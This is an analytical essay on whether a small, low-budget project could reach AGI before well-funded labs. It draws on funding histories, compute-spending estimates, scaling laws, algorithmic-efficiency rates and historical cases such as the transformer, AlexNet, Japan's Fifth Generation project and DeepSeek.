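Christiano's argument holds only if rivals know which route leads to AGI, as well as how valuable AGI is, and can take that route before a small project finishes. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would also be worth a fortune, but a drug company cannot tell from its value which molecule to test.

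Suppose there are 100 possible routes to AGI and exactly one works. Rich firms fund the five most promising, which between them have a 90 per cent chance of including the right one. The other 95 share the remaining 10 per cent equally, so a small project that picks one of them has a chance of about 1 in 950. If 95 small projects each tried a different one of these routes, there would be a 10 per cent chance that one of them had the right route. If that route was also cheap, the project could beat all the rich firms. So even when it is foolish to bet on any particular small project, it can be just as foolish to assume that none will succeed.

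*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines a "runway" as the period when researchers have made the key theoretical discoveries and understand the remaining problems well enough for a huge engineering project to solve them. The paper argues that money starts to matter most at this point and that extra money helps little before it. Even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, the paper argues, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet divided the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes.

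The extent to which people can divide a problem and work on its parts at once has been called its "surface area". The larger it is, the easier it is to buy progress, but a thousand researchers cannot speed up a discovery that depends on one person's next idea. Signs of a large surface area include a clear list of sub-problems, several ways round each obstacle, experiments that give quick results, and a known relationship between spending and performance.

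Levin and Maas described three possible situations, which have very different implications for small projects:

| Situation | What is still missing | What a small project could do |
|---|---|---|
| The runway lies ahead | Basic ideas, perhaps including some that nobody has imagined | Discover one of them |
| The runway has begun | Computing power, data and engineering | Little, unless it attracts a lot of money |
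| There is no runway | One final idea that costs almost nothing to apply | Reach AGI first |

The last row describes the clearest way a small project could win. Rich companies would build the chips and train the models, and someone with little money would then find a mathematical idea that made existing systems far more capable. The small project would pay only for the final step, but it would still need access to those systems, which a company could refuse to share.

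Levin and Maas thought it would be quite surprising if AGI had no "runway", a period in which a large, well-funded effort could greatly speed up its completion. They noted that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all required large-scale engineering. But these are all megaprojects, which require it by definition. A fair comparison would also include inventions that small groups made cheaply.

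In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway had most likely not begun. Sutskever's emails suggest that even people inside a leading lab can be unsure whether it has. In July 2017 he listed several key ideas still missing, then argued that researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware. On that view, money can produce ideas by paying for experiments, and the runway begins earlier than Levin and Maas's definition implies.

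### Would investors already be paying?

Levin and Maas also used investors' behaviour as evidence. Five technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year in 2020, but no AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They reasoned that rich companies would be investing far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach. Governments did not appear to have started a crash programme either. Levin and Maas thought the simplest explanation was that the runway had not begun.

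A sceptic could say of any poorly funded project that if it were close to AGI, someone would have funded it. The strength of this argument depends on how well investors can recognise a good idea. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of being close to AGI before we consider its funding. If investors would fail to fund it 30 per cent of the time when it was close and 90 per cent of the time when it was not, the lack of funding reduces that chance to about 4 per cent. If they would fail to fund it 80 per cent of the time even when it was close, and the other figures stay the same, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

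Goertzel's experience suggests that investors may struggle to judge whether an AGI project will succeed. He had spoken to interested people who could easily afford to fund his project, but they wanted more confidence that it would work. His design filled a 900-page book, and he expected the AI expert at a local university to tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. He thought only an astonishing demonstration would persuade them, and he needed money to produce one. The investors who turned him down may have been right about OpenCog, but they would have responded the same way to a sound design of the same length.

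Levin and Maas also acknowledge a gap in their inference. If AGI depends on one cheap final idea, there will be no runway and no wave of funding beforehand, and nobody will know AGI is close until it appears. Low investment would therefore not rule out AGI arriving next year. Investors can also move too early. Levin and Maas give the example of the US military's research agency, which mistakenly thought it was on the runway in the 1980s.

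The evidence from funding has since reversed. Levin and Maas estimated that a Manhattan-style AGI project would cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively more than the private sector could afford. OpenAI raised more than that in a single round in March 2026. Levin and Maas had also written that a lab which suddenly attracted vastly more funding had probably found a productive way to use it, so by that test the runway may have begun.

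But ordinary sales of AI could explain much of the investment too. If such large investment had a 90 per cent chance of happening when AGI was near and a 50 per cent chance when it was not, seeing it would raise a 10 per cent estimate that AGI is near to only about 17 per cent. Someone who dismissed AGI in 2020 because investors stayed away should, to be consistent, take it more seriously now that they are investing. Both inferences are about whether AGI is near for anyone, so neither shows that a small project must fail.

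### Keeping a lead with few machines

A small project that reached AGI first would still have to stay ahead of firms with far more chips. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a reason why a single project might do so. According to Tomasik's summary, the outside world may have much more research ability in total but apply little of it to the system the project is building. Concentrated effort on that one system could therefore keep the project ahead.

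Tomasik replied that this depends on how much progress a given number of people can make. About 15 people spent roughly four years on Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, but they used tools that millions of others had developed, and Watson was a far smaller advance than AGI would be. Similarly, a self-improving AGI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, but Tomasik expected the world to have more than 10,000 AI developers by then.

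Bostrom also suggested that funding for hardware might multiply once a system had demonstrably reached human level. Tomasik thought an all-out race might increase funding for AI 10- or 50-fold, but that most of the rush would come before human level, since companies and armies would not ignore an AI almost as capable as a person. A small team that could demonstrate AGI would probably attract a much larger increase than the field as a whole.

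To raise money for more machines, a small team that had built AGI would have to show investors what it had done. Rivals would then learn that AGI was possible and perhaps how the team had achieved it. If the team kept its work secret, it would protect the method but have few machines on which to use it. The claim that a small project could not keep its lead while staying small is therefore more convincing than the claim that it could not reach AGI first. The claim about keeping the lead fails only if the AGI can improve itself quickly on the team's existing hardware, or can earn money without revealing that it is AGI.

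### OpenAI as a test case

OpenAI is the natural test of these arguments because its founders discussed them in writing before anyone knew how the company would do. It announced a $1 billion funding commitment in 2015, after Musk objected that $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, a total of about $135 million. That was far more than a few million dollars but little compared with its rivals' resources. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google's main AI lab had about 100,000 graphics processors, compared with OpenAI's 600.

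OpenAI's later success does not refute Musk's forecast, though people sometimes cite it as proof that he was wrong. OpenAI's account from March 2024 says that he put its probability of success at 0 when he left. But his December 2018 email made the forecast conditional on OpenAI's resources not changing dramatically, and they did change. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019 and secured $1 billion from Microsoft that year. Its March 2026 funding round alone was about 900 times as large as the $135 million it had received in donations. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have achieved with the donations alone.

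Musk's claim that OpenAI needed billions a year "immediately" turned out to be wrong. Microsoft's $1 billion was to be spread over several years, and Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that no AI lab yet had multibillion-dollar annual funding. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3, which they called perhaps the most startling AI advance of the past year. They cited an estimate that its final training used $12 million worth of computing. Staff and earlier experiments added to the cost, but OpenAI had become relevant to Google with less money than Musk thought it needed.

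OpenAI's leaders agreed with Musk that they needed much more money, and they broke with him mainly over control. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his carmaker, Tesla, which he thought was the only way to compete with Google. In January 2018 Brockman told him that investors were very eager to fund OpenAI. The previous August, when the company still relied on donations, an OpenAI program had beaten the world's best players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk wrote in response that it was time for OpenAI's next step. The donations had paid for a demonstration good enough to attract larger sums, and Goertzel had no such demonstration.

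The case therefore supports the view that a promising small project can become a large one. It gives no example of a project that stayed small and kept up with Google, and no evidence about the minimum cost of AGI. It is also only one company, and people study it because it succeeded. Other groups may have had equally good early results but failed to raise money, and few people would have heard of them.

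Musk's email also unintentionally gives a reason not to judge projects by their budgets. He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, which he called "hopelessly behind" his own company, SpaceX. Bezos was then one of the richest people in the world, so a lack of money was probably not what held Blue Origin back.

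## What spending buys at the AI frontier

Musk told OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year but did not break the sum down. A leading AI developer spends most of its money on computing and uses most of that computing for research that never appears in a product.

### Where the money goes

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Running its models for users took $1.8 billion, and research and development took the other $5 billion. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6 per cent of that $5 billion, or roughly $500 million, went on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September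 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

Epoch AI has also estimated total spending, including staff, at three other companies. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, published their figures when they went public in January 2026.

| Share of total spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
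|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

If a project with $5 million divided its money as MiniMax did, it would have about $2.3 million for research computing. About $500,000 of that would go to final training runs.

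The table does not list data separately, but an Epoch AI newsletter on software progress estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on it, including on practice environments in which models learn to do tasks. Spending on staff is also becoming harder to separate from spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the use of AI coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

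Serving paying customers has become a smaller part of Anthropic's computing bill, even though its sales have grown rapidly. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used at most 27 per cent of that to serve paying customers, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. It spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of its models. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

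### The price of one training run

When people quote the cost of a model, they often mean the cost of its final training run. Epoch AI estimated this for GPT-4.5 by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per hour. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, so even the cost of a single run is very uncertain.

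The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Suppose a company tests eight designs for $10 million each, finds one that works and spends $40 million training it at full size. The model cost $120 million in total, and a competitor who started with only enough for the final run would probably have run out of money before finding the design. On Denain and Wu's figures, research computing as a whole cost OpenAI about 10 times as much as its final runs, Z.ai 8 times as much and MiniMax 4.4 times as much, excluding salaries. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a cost of a few million dollars for one of its models, but that figure covered only the final run.

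These ratios are for spending, and the ratios for computation may be lower. Chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next test, but they stay busy during a final run.

A follower may not need to repeat all of the leader's experiments. It can read published research, study how a leading model behaves, or train its own model on the leading model's answers (distillation). Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax did, at 22.6 per cent, but Z.ai spent 12.3 per cent, close to OpenAI's share. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save. Still, a model may cost much more to build first than second, so a follower's low costs are poor evidence that a small project could have been first.

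### Scaling laws

Developers spend so much on computing partly because the result is fairly predictable. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its mistakes. Its average prediction error falls as training compute grows, roughly according to

error = E + k / C^b

where C is training compute and E is the error that would remain however long the training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants k and b by experiment. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent.

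| Exponent b | Cut in reducible error from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1 million times as much |
| 0.093 | 19% | about 1,700 times as much |
| 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times as much |

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They cite 0.154 from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which used different data and split text into pieces differently. Whatever the exponent, going from a $1 million run to a $10 million run reduces the error by the same proportion as going from $100 million to $1 billion. A small project therefore gets more improvement per extra dollar, but the richer project still gets the better model.

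In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. They recommended using extra compute mainly to make models larger, while increasing the amount of training text more slowly. Hoffmann's team later found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, and other researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his test models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 models. By that estimate, a developer that followed the old advice at that scale would have wasted almost three quarters of its compute, though nobody knows how many developers did.

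Both laws describe only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason at length before answering, which uses compute for every question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to these reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in first-stage compute.

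A better model no longer always requires a bigger training run, so OpenAI's spending on training has become less regular. OpenAI used to train each whole-number generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the last, but Epoch AI calls GPT-5 an exception and estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5 did. Having a model reason at length is expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but a small team that only wanted to prove its system worked could pay for a few thousand long answers.

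### Money or ideas?

It is hard to tell how much of a leading model's performance comes from money, because rich developers also hire many of the people with the best ideas. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and ran a regression that divided differences in score among four causes:

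- training compute
- progress shared by the whole field
- the developer's own methods, or "secret sauce"
- anything peculiar to a single model.

A tenfold increase in compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2. At that rate, a model that scored 50 per cent, after adjusting for guessing, would score 69 per cent with ten times the compute and 83 per cent with a hundred times. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in performance, while differences specific to individual models explained 47 per cent. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in compute efficiency.

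Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. The top score in their data rose from 30 per cent, for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, to 85 per cent, for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. That is a rise of 2.5 on the regression's logarithmic scale. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and a better secret sauce 0.3. These add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently for an OpenAI model, which subtracted about 1.3.

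The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A few months after the model came out, Berg and Ho wrote that the largest training run so far, for Grok 3 from Musk's company xAI, had used about a tenth as much. With a tenth of the compute, scaling would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without that source's estimates, and compute remained the main cause.

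The estimate that training compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of progress at the frontier excludes ten reasoning models, because the amount of compute they used while answering was unknown. Including them lowered the estimated share, though training compute remained the largest factor. Today's leading models all reason at length, so the estimate may be too high for them.

Ideas mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to score about 15 per cent fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. These reductions would help a small project match an old result, but they contributed little to new records.

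Gundlach and colleagues asked whether better methods help rich developers more. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, they trained small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

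They then compared the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extending this trend to the compute of 2023 models, they estimated that the transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the corrected scaling law and 2.6 for everything else gives a total saving of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the corrected scaling law, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88 per cent of that saving when measured logarithmically.

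Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers benefit more from new methods than small ones do. But their low-end example is 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would take a modern chip less than a minute. At $2 per chip-hour, with the chip running at a quarter of its top speed, $3 million buys about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 100 times the scale at which they estimate the 3,360-fold saving, so a team with a few million dollars can already get nearly all of it. It would miss only future methods that need even more compute to be useful.

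A team with little money might also fail to recognise its own best idea. If a method's advantage grows with scale, it will look like a minor improvement in cheap tests, and only a team that can afford a large test will learn that it is a major one.

The 352-fold figure should be treated with caution because it extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Gundlach's team also did not test better training data, which accounts for a large part of progress according to the Epoch AI newsletter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements worked better at large scales, but suggests this may be because developers were expanding their compute and looked for methods that suited it. If so, researchers limited to little compute might find methods that work well at small scales.

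### How fast the same result gets cheaper

A small project's prospects depend heavily on algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of how fast it improves range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold saving works out at 2.1-fold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2-fold (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8), derived from the falling prices of models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

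Higher estimates mostly come from finding the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of performance, and tracking how that amount falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found a median fall of about 10-fold a year, with individual results from 2-fold to 400-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, reached 60-fold a year by taking a weighted average of such trends, and the author chose the weights by judgement. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

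Part of the disagreement is about whether to count distillation, which can save an enormous amount of compute. The Epoch AI newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of an earlier model's abilities for 3 per cent of the compute. But distillation needs a better model to copy, so it lowers costs only for followers. The newsletter's best guess for all kinds of progress combined is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. A rate nearer 3-fold seems safer to assume for a project that has no better model to copy.

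### How far behind a smaller budget puts a project

Suppose a leader spends B to reach some level of performance, and the cost of reaching that level then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs B / g^t. A project whose budget is R times smaller can afford it once g^t equals R, so

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

A project with a budget 100 times smaller lags about 4.2 years behind if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and 2.6 years behind if it improves 6-fold.

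| Yearly efficiency gain | Budget 10 times smaller | 100 times smaller | 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Cheaper hardware shortens these lags. If the amount of computing a dollar buys also grows 1.3-fold each year, the 4.2-year lag falls to 3.4 years and the 2.6-year lag to 2.2 years.

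R compares the small project's budget with what the leader spent when it first reached the level, which was much less than leaders spend now. To compare budgets in the same year, we need the growth rate of effective compute, Open Philanthropy's term for physical compute multiplied by software quality. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5-fold a year. With a 3-fold annual gain in software efficiency, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A project with a hundredth of the leader's compute this year is then ln(100) / ln(15), or 1.7 years, behind.

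To stay only 1.7 years behind, the project has to increase its compute 5-fold every year as well. If its compute stays the same, its effective compute grows only 3-fold a year, and the project falls about seven months further behind each year.

We can compare these figures with the measured lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That figure covers only cyber abilities, but Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that people could expect unrestricted access to most frontier abilities in less than a year. Both lags are much shorter than the 2.6 to 4.2 years for a project with a hundredth of the budget.

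But the makers of these models also spend a lot. Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to June 2025, and OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, only about 23 times as much. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a 23-fold difference in spending gives a lag of about 14 months. For the lag to be six and a half months, efficiency would have to improve about 65-fold a year, which is close to MIRI's estimate for catching up. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the budgets and the lag are from different years and Z.ai may have narrowed the spending gap.

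Distillation could explain some of the speed with which followers catch up. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model. They found only very weak evidence that Z.ai had done something similar. If leading developers found a way to stop distillation, followers might take considerably longer.

The formula also applies only to levels that somebody has already reached, and nobody has yet built AGI. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a test of six models on the organisation's own work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

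### Similar sums, different results

Musk founded xAI in 2023, long after its main competitors, and it caught up by spending heavily. Berg and Ho report that xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive. Less than two years after its founding, xAI had trained Grok 3 with more compute than any earlier model. In Mertens and colleagues' data, xAI's larger models also scored highest relative to their compute, though the margins of error are wide.

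Money did not give xAI a lasting lead. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026, but the two highest-scoring models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029 to rent some of its computers. For now, Anthropic is willing to pay more for that computing power than SpaceX expects to gain by using it itself.

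Meta's models have been weaker than its resources would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Meta and Google together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although each company's AI lab may use only half of what the company owns. Among the larger models in Mertens and colleagues' data, Meta's had the lowest scores relative to their compute of any major developer's. According to the regression, Meta needed about 30 times as much compute as OpenAI for the same score. This estimate is very rough because OpenAI does not publish its training compute.

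Anthropic has done well against OpenAI, a richer competitor. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If it spends the same amount in the fourth quarter, its total for the year will be about $29 billion. In September its best model scored 164 on Epoch AI's index, against 166 for OpenAI's, and led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about two thirds higher than OpenAI's.

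OpenAI's advantage in computing is smaller than it looks. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, spending 1.7 times as much gives a lead of only two or three months, which a good idea or a bad decision could easily outweigh. Anthropic may still suffer for having bought less, since it told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply.

Anthropic also reached the frontier while spending little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Customers' payments had covered most of the rest of its spending. A project that can sell useful products on the way to AGI therefore needs less outside funding than its total budget suggests.

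All these companies spend billions. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is 10,000 times that of a team with $5 million, which puts the team 8.4 years behind if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, or 5.1 years behind if it improves 6-fold. Even if the team had a secret idea as valuable as the switch from LSTMs to transformers, a 352-fold efficiency gain, OpenAI would still have 28 times as much effective compute. If AGI depends mainly on effective compute, the team would need a further 28-fold improvement to catch up, and would have to keep both ideas from its rivals until it finished.

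## AI advances on small budgets and AI failures on large ones

The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a 352-fold gain in efficiency, cost very little to test. Its eight inventors, most of them at Google, trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $1,300.

### Two cheap experiments

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) presented the transformer as a better way to translate. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle. A transformer uses the whole chip because it compares all the words at once, through a technique called attention. It beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, and needed less computation to train.

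The $1,300 leaves out most of what Google paid. If eight researchers cost $300,000 a year each and spent half a year on the project, their salaries came to $1.2 million, about 900 times the computing bill for the final run. They also built on a 2014 paper in which Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, and two colleagues introduced attention for translation.

The method behind Google's 2017 translation model changed the whole field only when developers used it in larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 used about 14,000 times as much computation as the 2017 model, at an estimated cost of $12 million. Google had paid for the discovery, but it published the method, and OpenAI did more with it at first. A small project could have afforded the 2017 experiment but not GPT-3, which showed how much the method was worth.

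AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was cheaper still. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per photograph. AlexNet was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

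The main ideas already existed. Yann LeCun had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in the 1980s, and Dan Cireșan's team in Switzerland had won image contests with networks trained on graphics cards. Krizhevsky's team added some improvements and showed that the method worked on a much harder problem.

Other people had also paid for the two things AlexNet needed most, which the Toronto team could not have covered with a university grant. Gamers had funded the development of fast graphics chips. The training photographs came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group had built by paying almost 49,000 online workers to label pictures.

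AlexNet changed computer vision with little further spending, because its result in the ImageNet contest was public and other researchers could afford the same graphics cards. Within two years, nearly all the leading entrants used similar networks. Turning the method into products took much more money. Google began by paying $44 million for a company with no products that AlexNet's three creators had recently founded.

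### Two expensive failures

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. It wanted computers that could reason, converse and translate, and planned to build them by running logic programs on many processors at once. In logic programming, people write facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows from them.

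The project ran for ten years. Andrew Pollack of The New York Times put its cost at more than $400 million in 1992, when the government offered to give the software away. Engineers had built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them, because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that specialised ones offered little advantage.

Logic programming was also the wrong method for the project's larger aims. A computer that understands ordinary conversation needs an enormous amount of knowledge, much of which people cannot state as rules. Faster machines would have drawn conclusions from the available rules more quickly but would not have supplied the missing knowledge.

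The US government saw the Japanese project as a threat and responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Department of Defense spent $1 billion on it over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The programme ranged from chip factories to AI software, and its planners promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

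By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changes in light caused it to make mistakes. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its AI spending in the late 1980s and gave more attention to fast parallel computers, an area where the programme had done better.

A better method for driving already existed on a small scale. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a neural network with only 29 units in its middle layer to steer a van. DARPA helped fund the work. The van followed a 400-metre path at half a metre per second, slower than a person walks. Today's driving systems also learn from examples, but they use much larger networks.

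Hardware would have held back even a programme devoted entirely to neural networks. The Connection Machine CM-2 of 1987, a parallel computer with up to 65,536 simple processors, could do about 2.5 billion arithmetic operations a second. The two graphics cards used to train AlexNet had a combined top speed of about 3.2 trillion. If both systems ran at the same fraction of their listed speed, a CM-2 would have needed about 19 years to train AlexNet. Nineteen CM-2s working together perfectly could have done it in one year, but nobody then had the million labelled photographs needed for the training.

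Both projects therefore failed because of their methods and because computers were too slow, but the choice of method hurt the Japanese project more, while slow computers did more harm to the American vehicle. More funding in 1985 could have paid for more computers, but not for the computers of 2012, which took an entire industry 25 years of investment to develop.

### What DeepSeek's figures leave out

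DeepSeek, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became the best-known recent case of AI developed on a small budget. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Research computing cost the three companies in the previous section between 4.4 and 10 times as much as their final runs. If DeepSeek's ratio was in the same range, V3's share of the research computing would be $25 million to $56 million, not including salaries. The final run used 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

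Guo and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that DeepSeek spent $294,000 on R1, its reasoning model, but that figure covers only the reinforcement learning and related steps that turned V3 into R1. Anyone starting from scratch would also have had to pay for V3, which brings the cost of the two runs to nearly $5.9 million.

V3 mostly reproduced abilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o had shown seven months earlier, but DeepSeek's engineers found new ways to save memory and computation. R1 also had a precedent in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. But OpenAI had kept the details secret, so DeepSeek had to work out its own method. One version of R1 learned to check and correct its own work without any human-written examples of reasoning. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, meaning training on their output. Guo and colleagues denied doing so deliberately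 but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek is good evidence that a well-equipped follower can do original work cheaply, but not that a team with only $5.9 million could have done the same.

### Tiny models and hard puzzles

The best recent results on truly small budgets come from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles.

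*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) described the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with 7 million parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's R1. TRM keeps a current answer and separate working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle three times. It can run the whole process up to 16 times, which lets a tiny network do a lot of computation on one puzzle.

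Training TRM took about three days on four H100 chips, which costs roughly $580 at $2 per chip-hour. TRM solved 44.6 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, more than R1 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's Grok 4 did better, with 66.7 and 16 per cent.

TRM contained a new idea, though it simplified an earlier model with 27 million parameters that scored 40.3 and 5 per cent. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a network with two layers did better than one with four, probably because the larger one memorised its few training examples. This result doesn't contradict the scaling laws, because they describe models with plenty of data and TRM had very little.

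TRM is also very narrow. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program, and it needs separate training for each kind of puzzle. The version that scored highest on Sudoku, at 87.4 per cent, solved none of the mazes in another test. A general language model attempts ARC puzzles with the same network it uses for everything else, so the $580 spent on TRM bought a much narrower system than the money spent on a frontier model.

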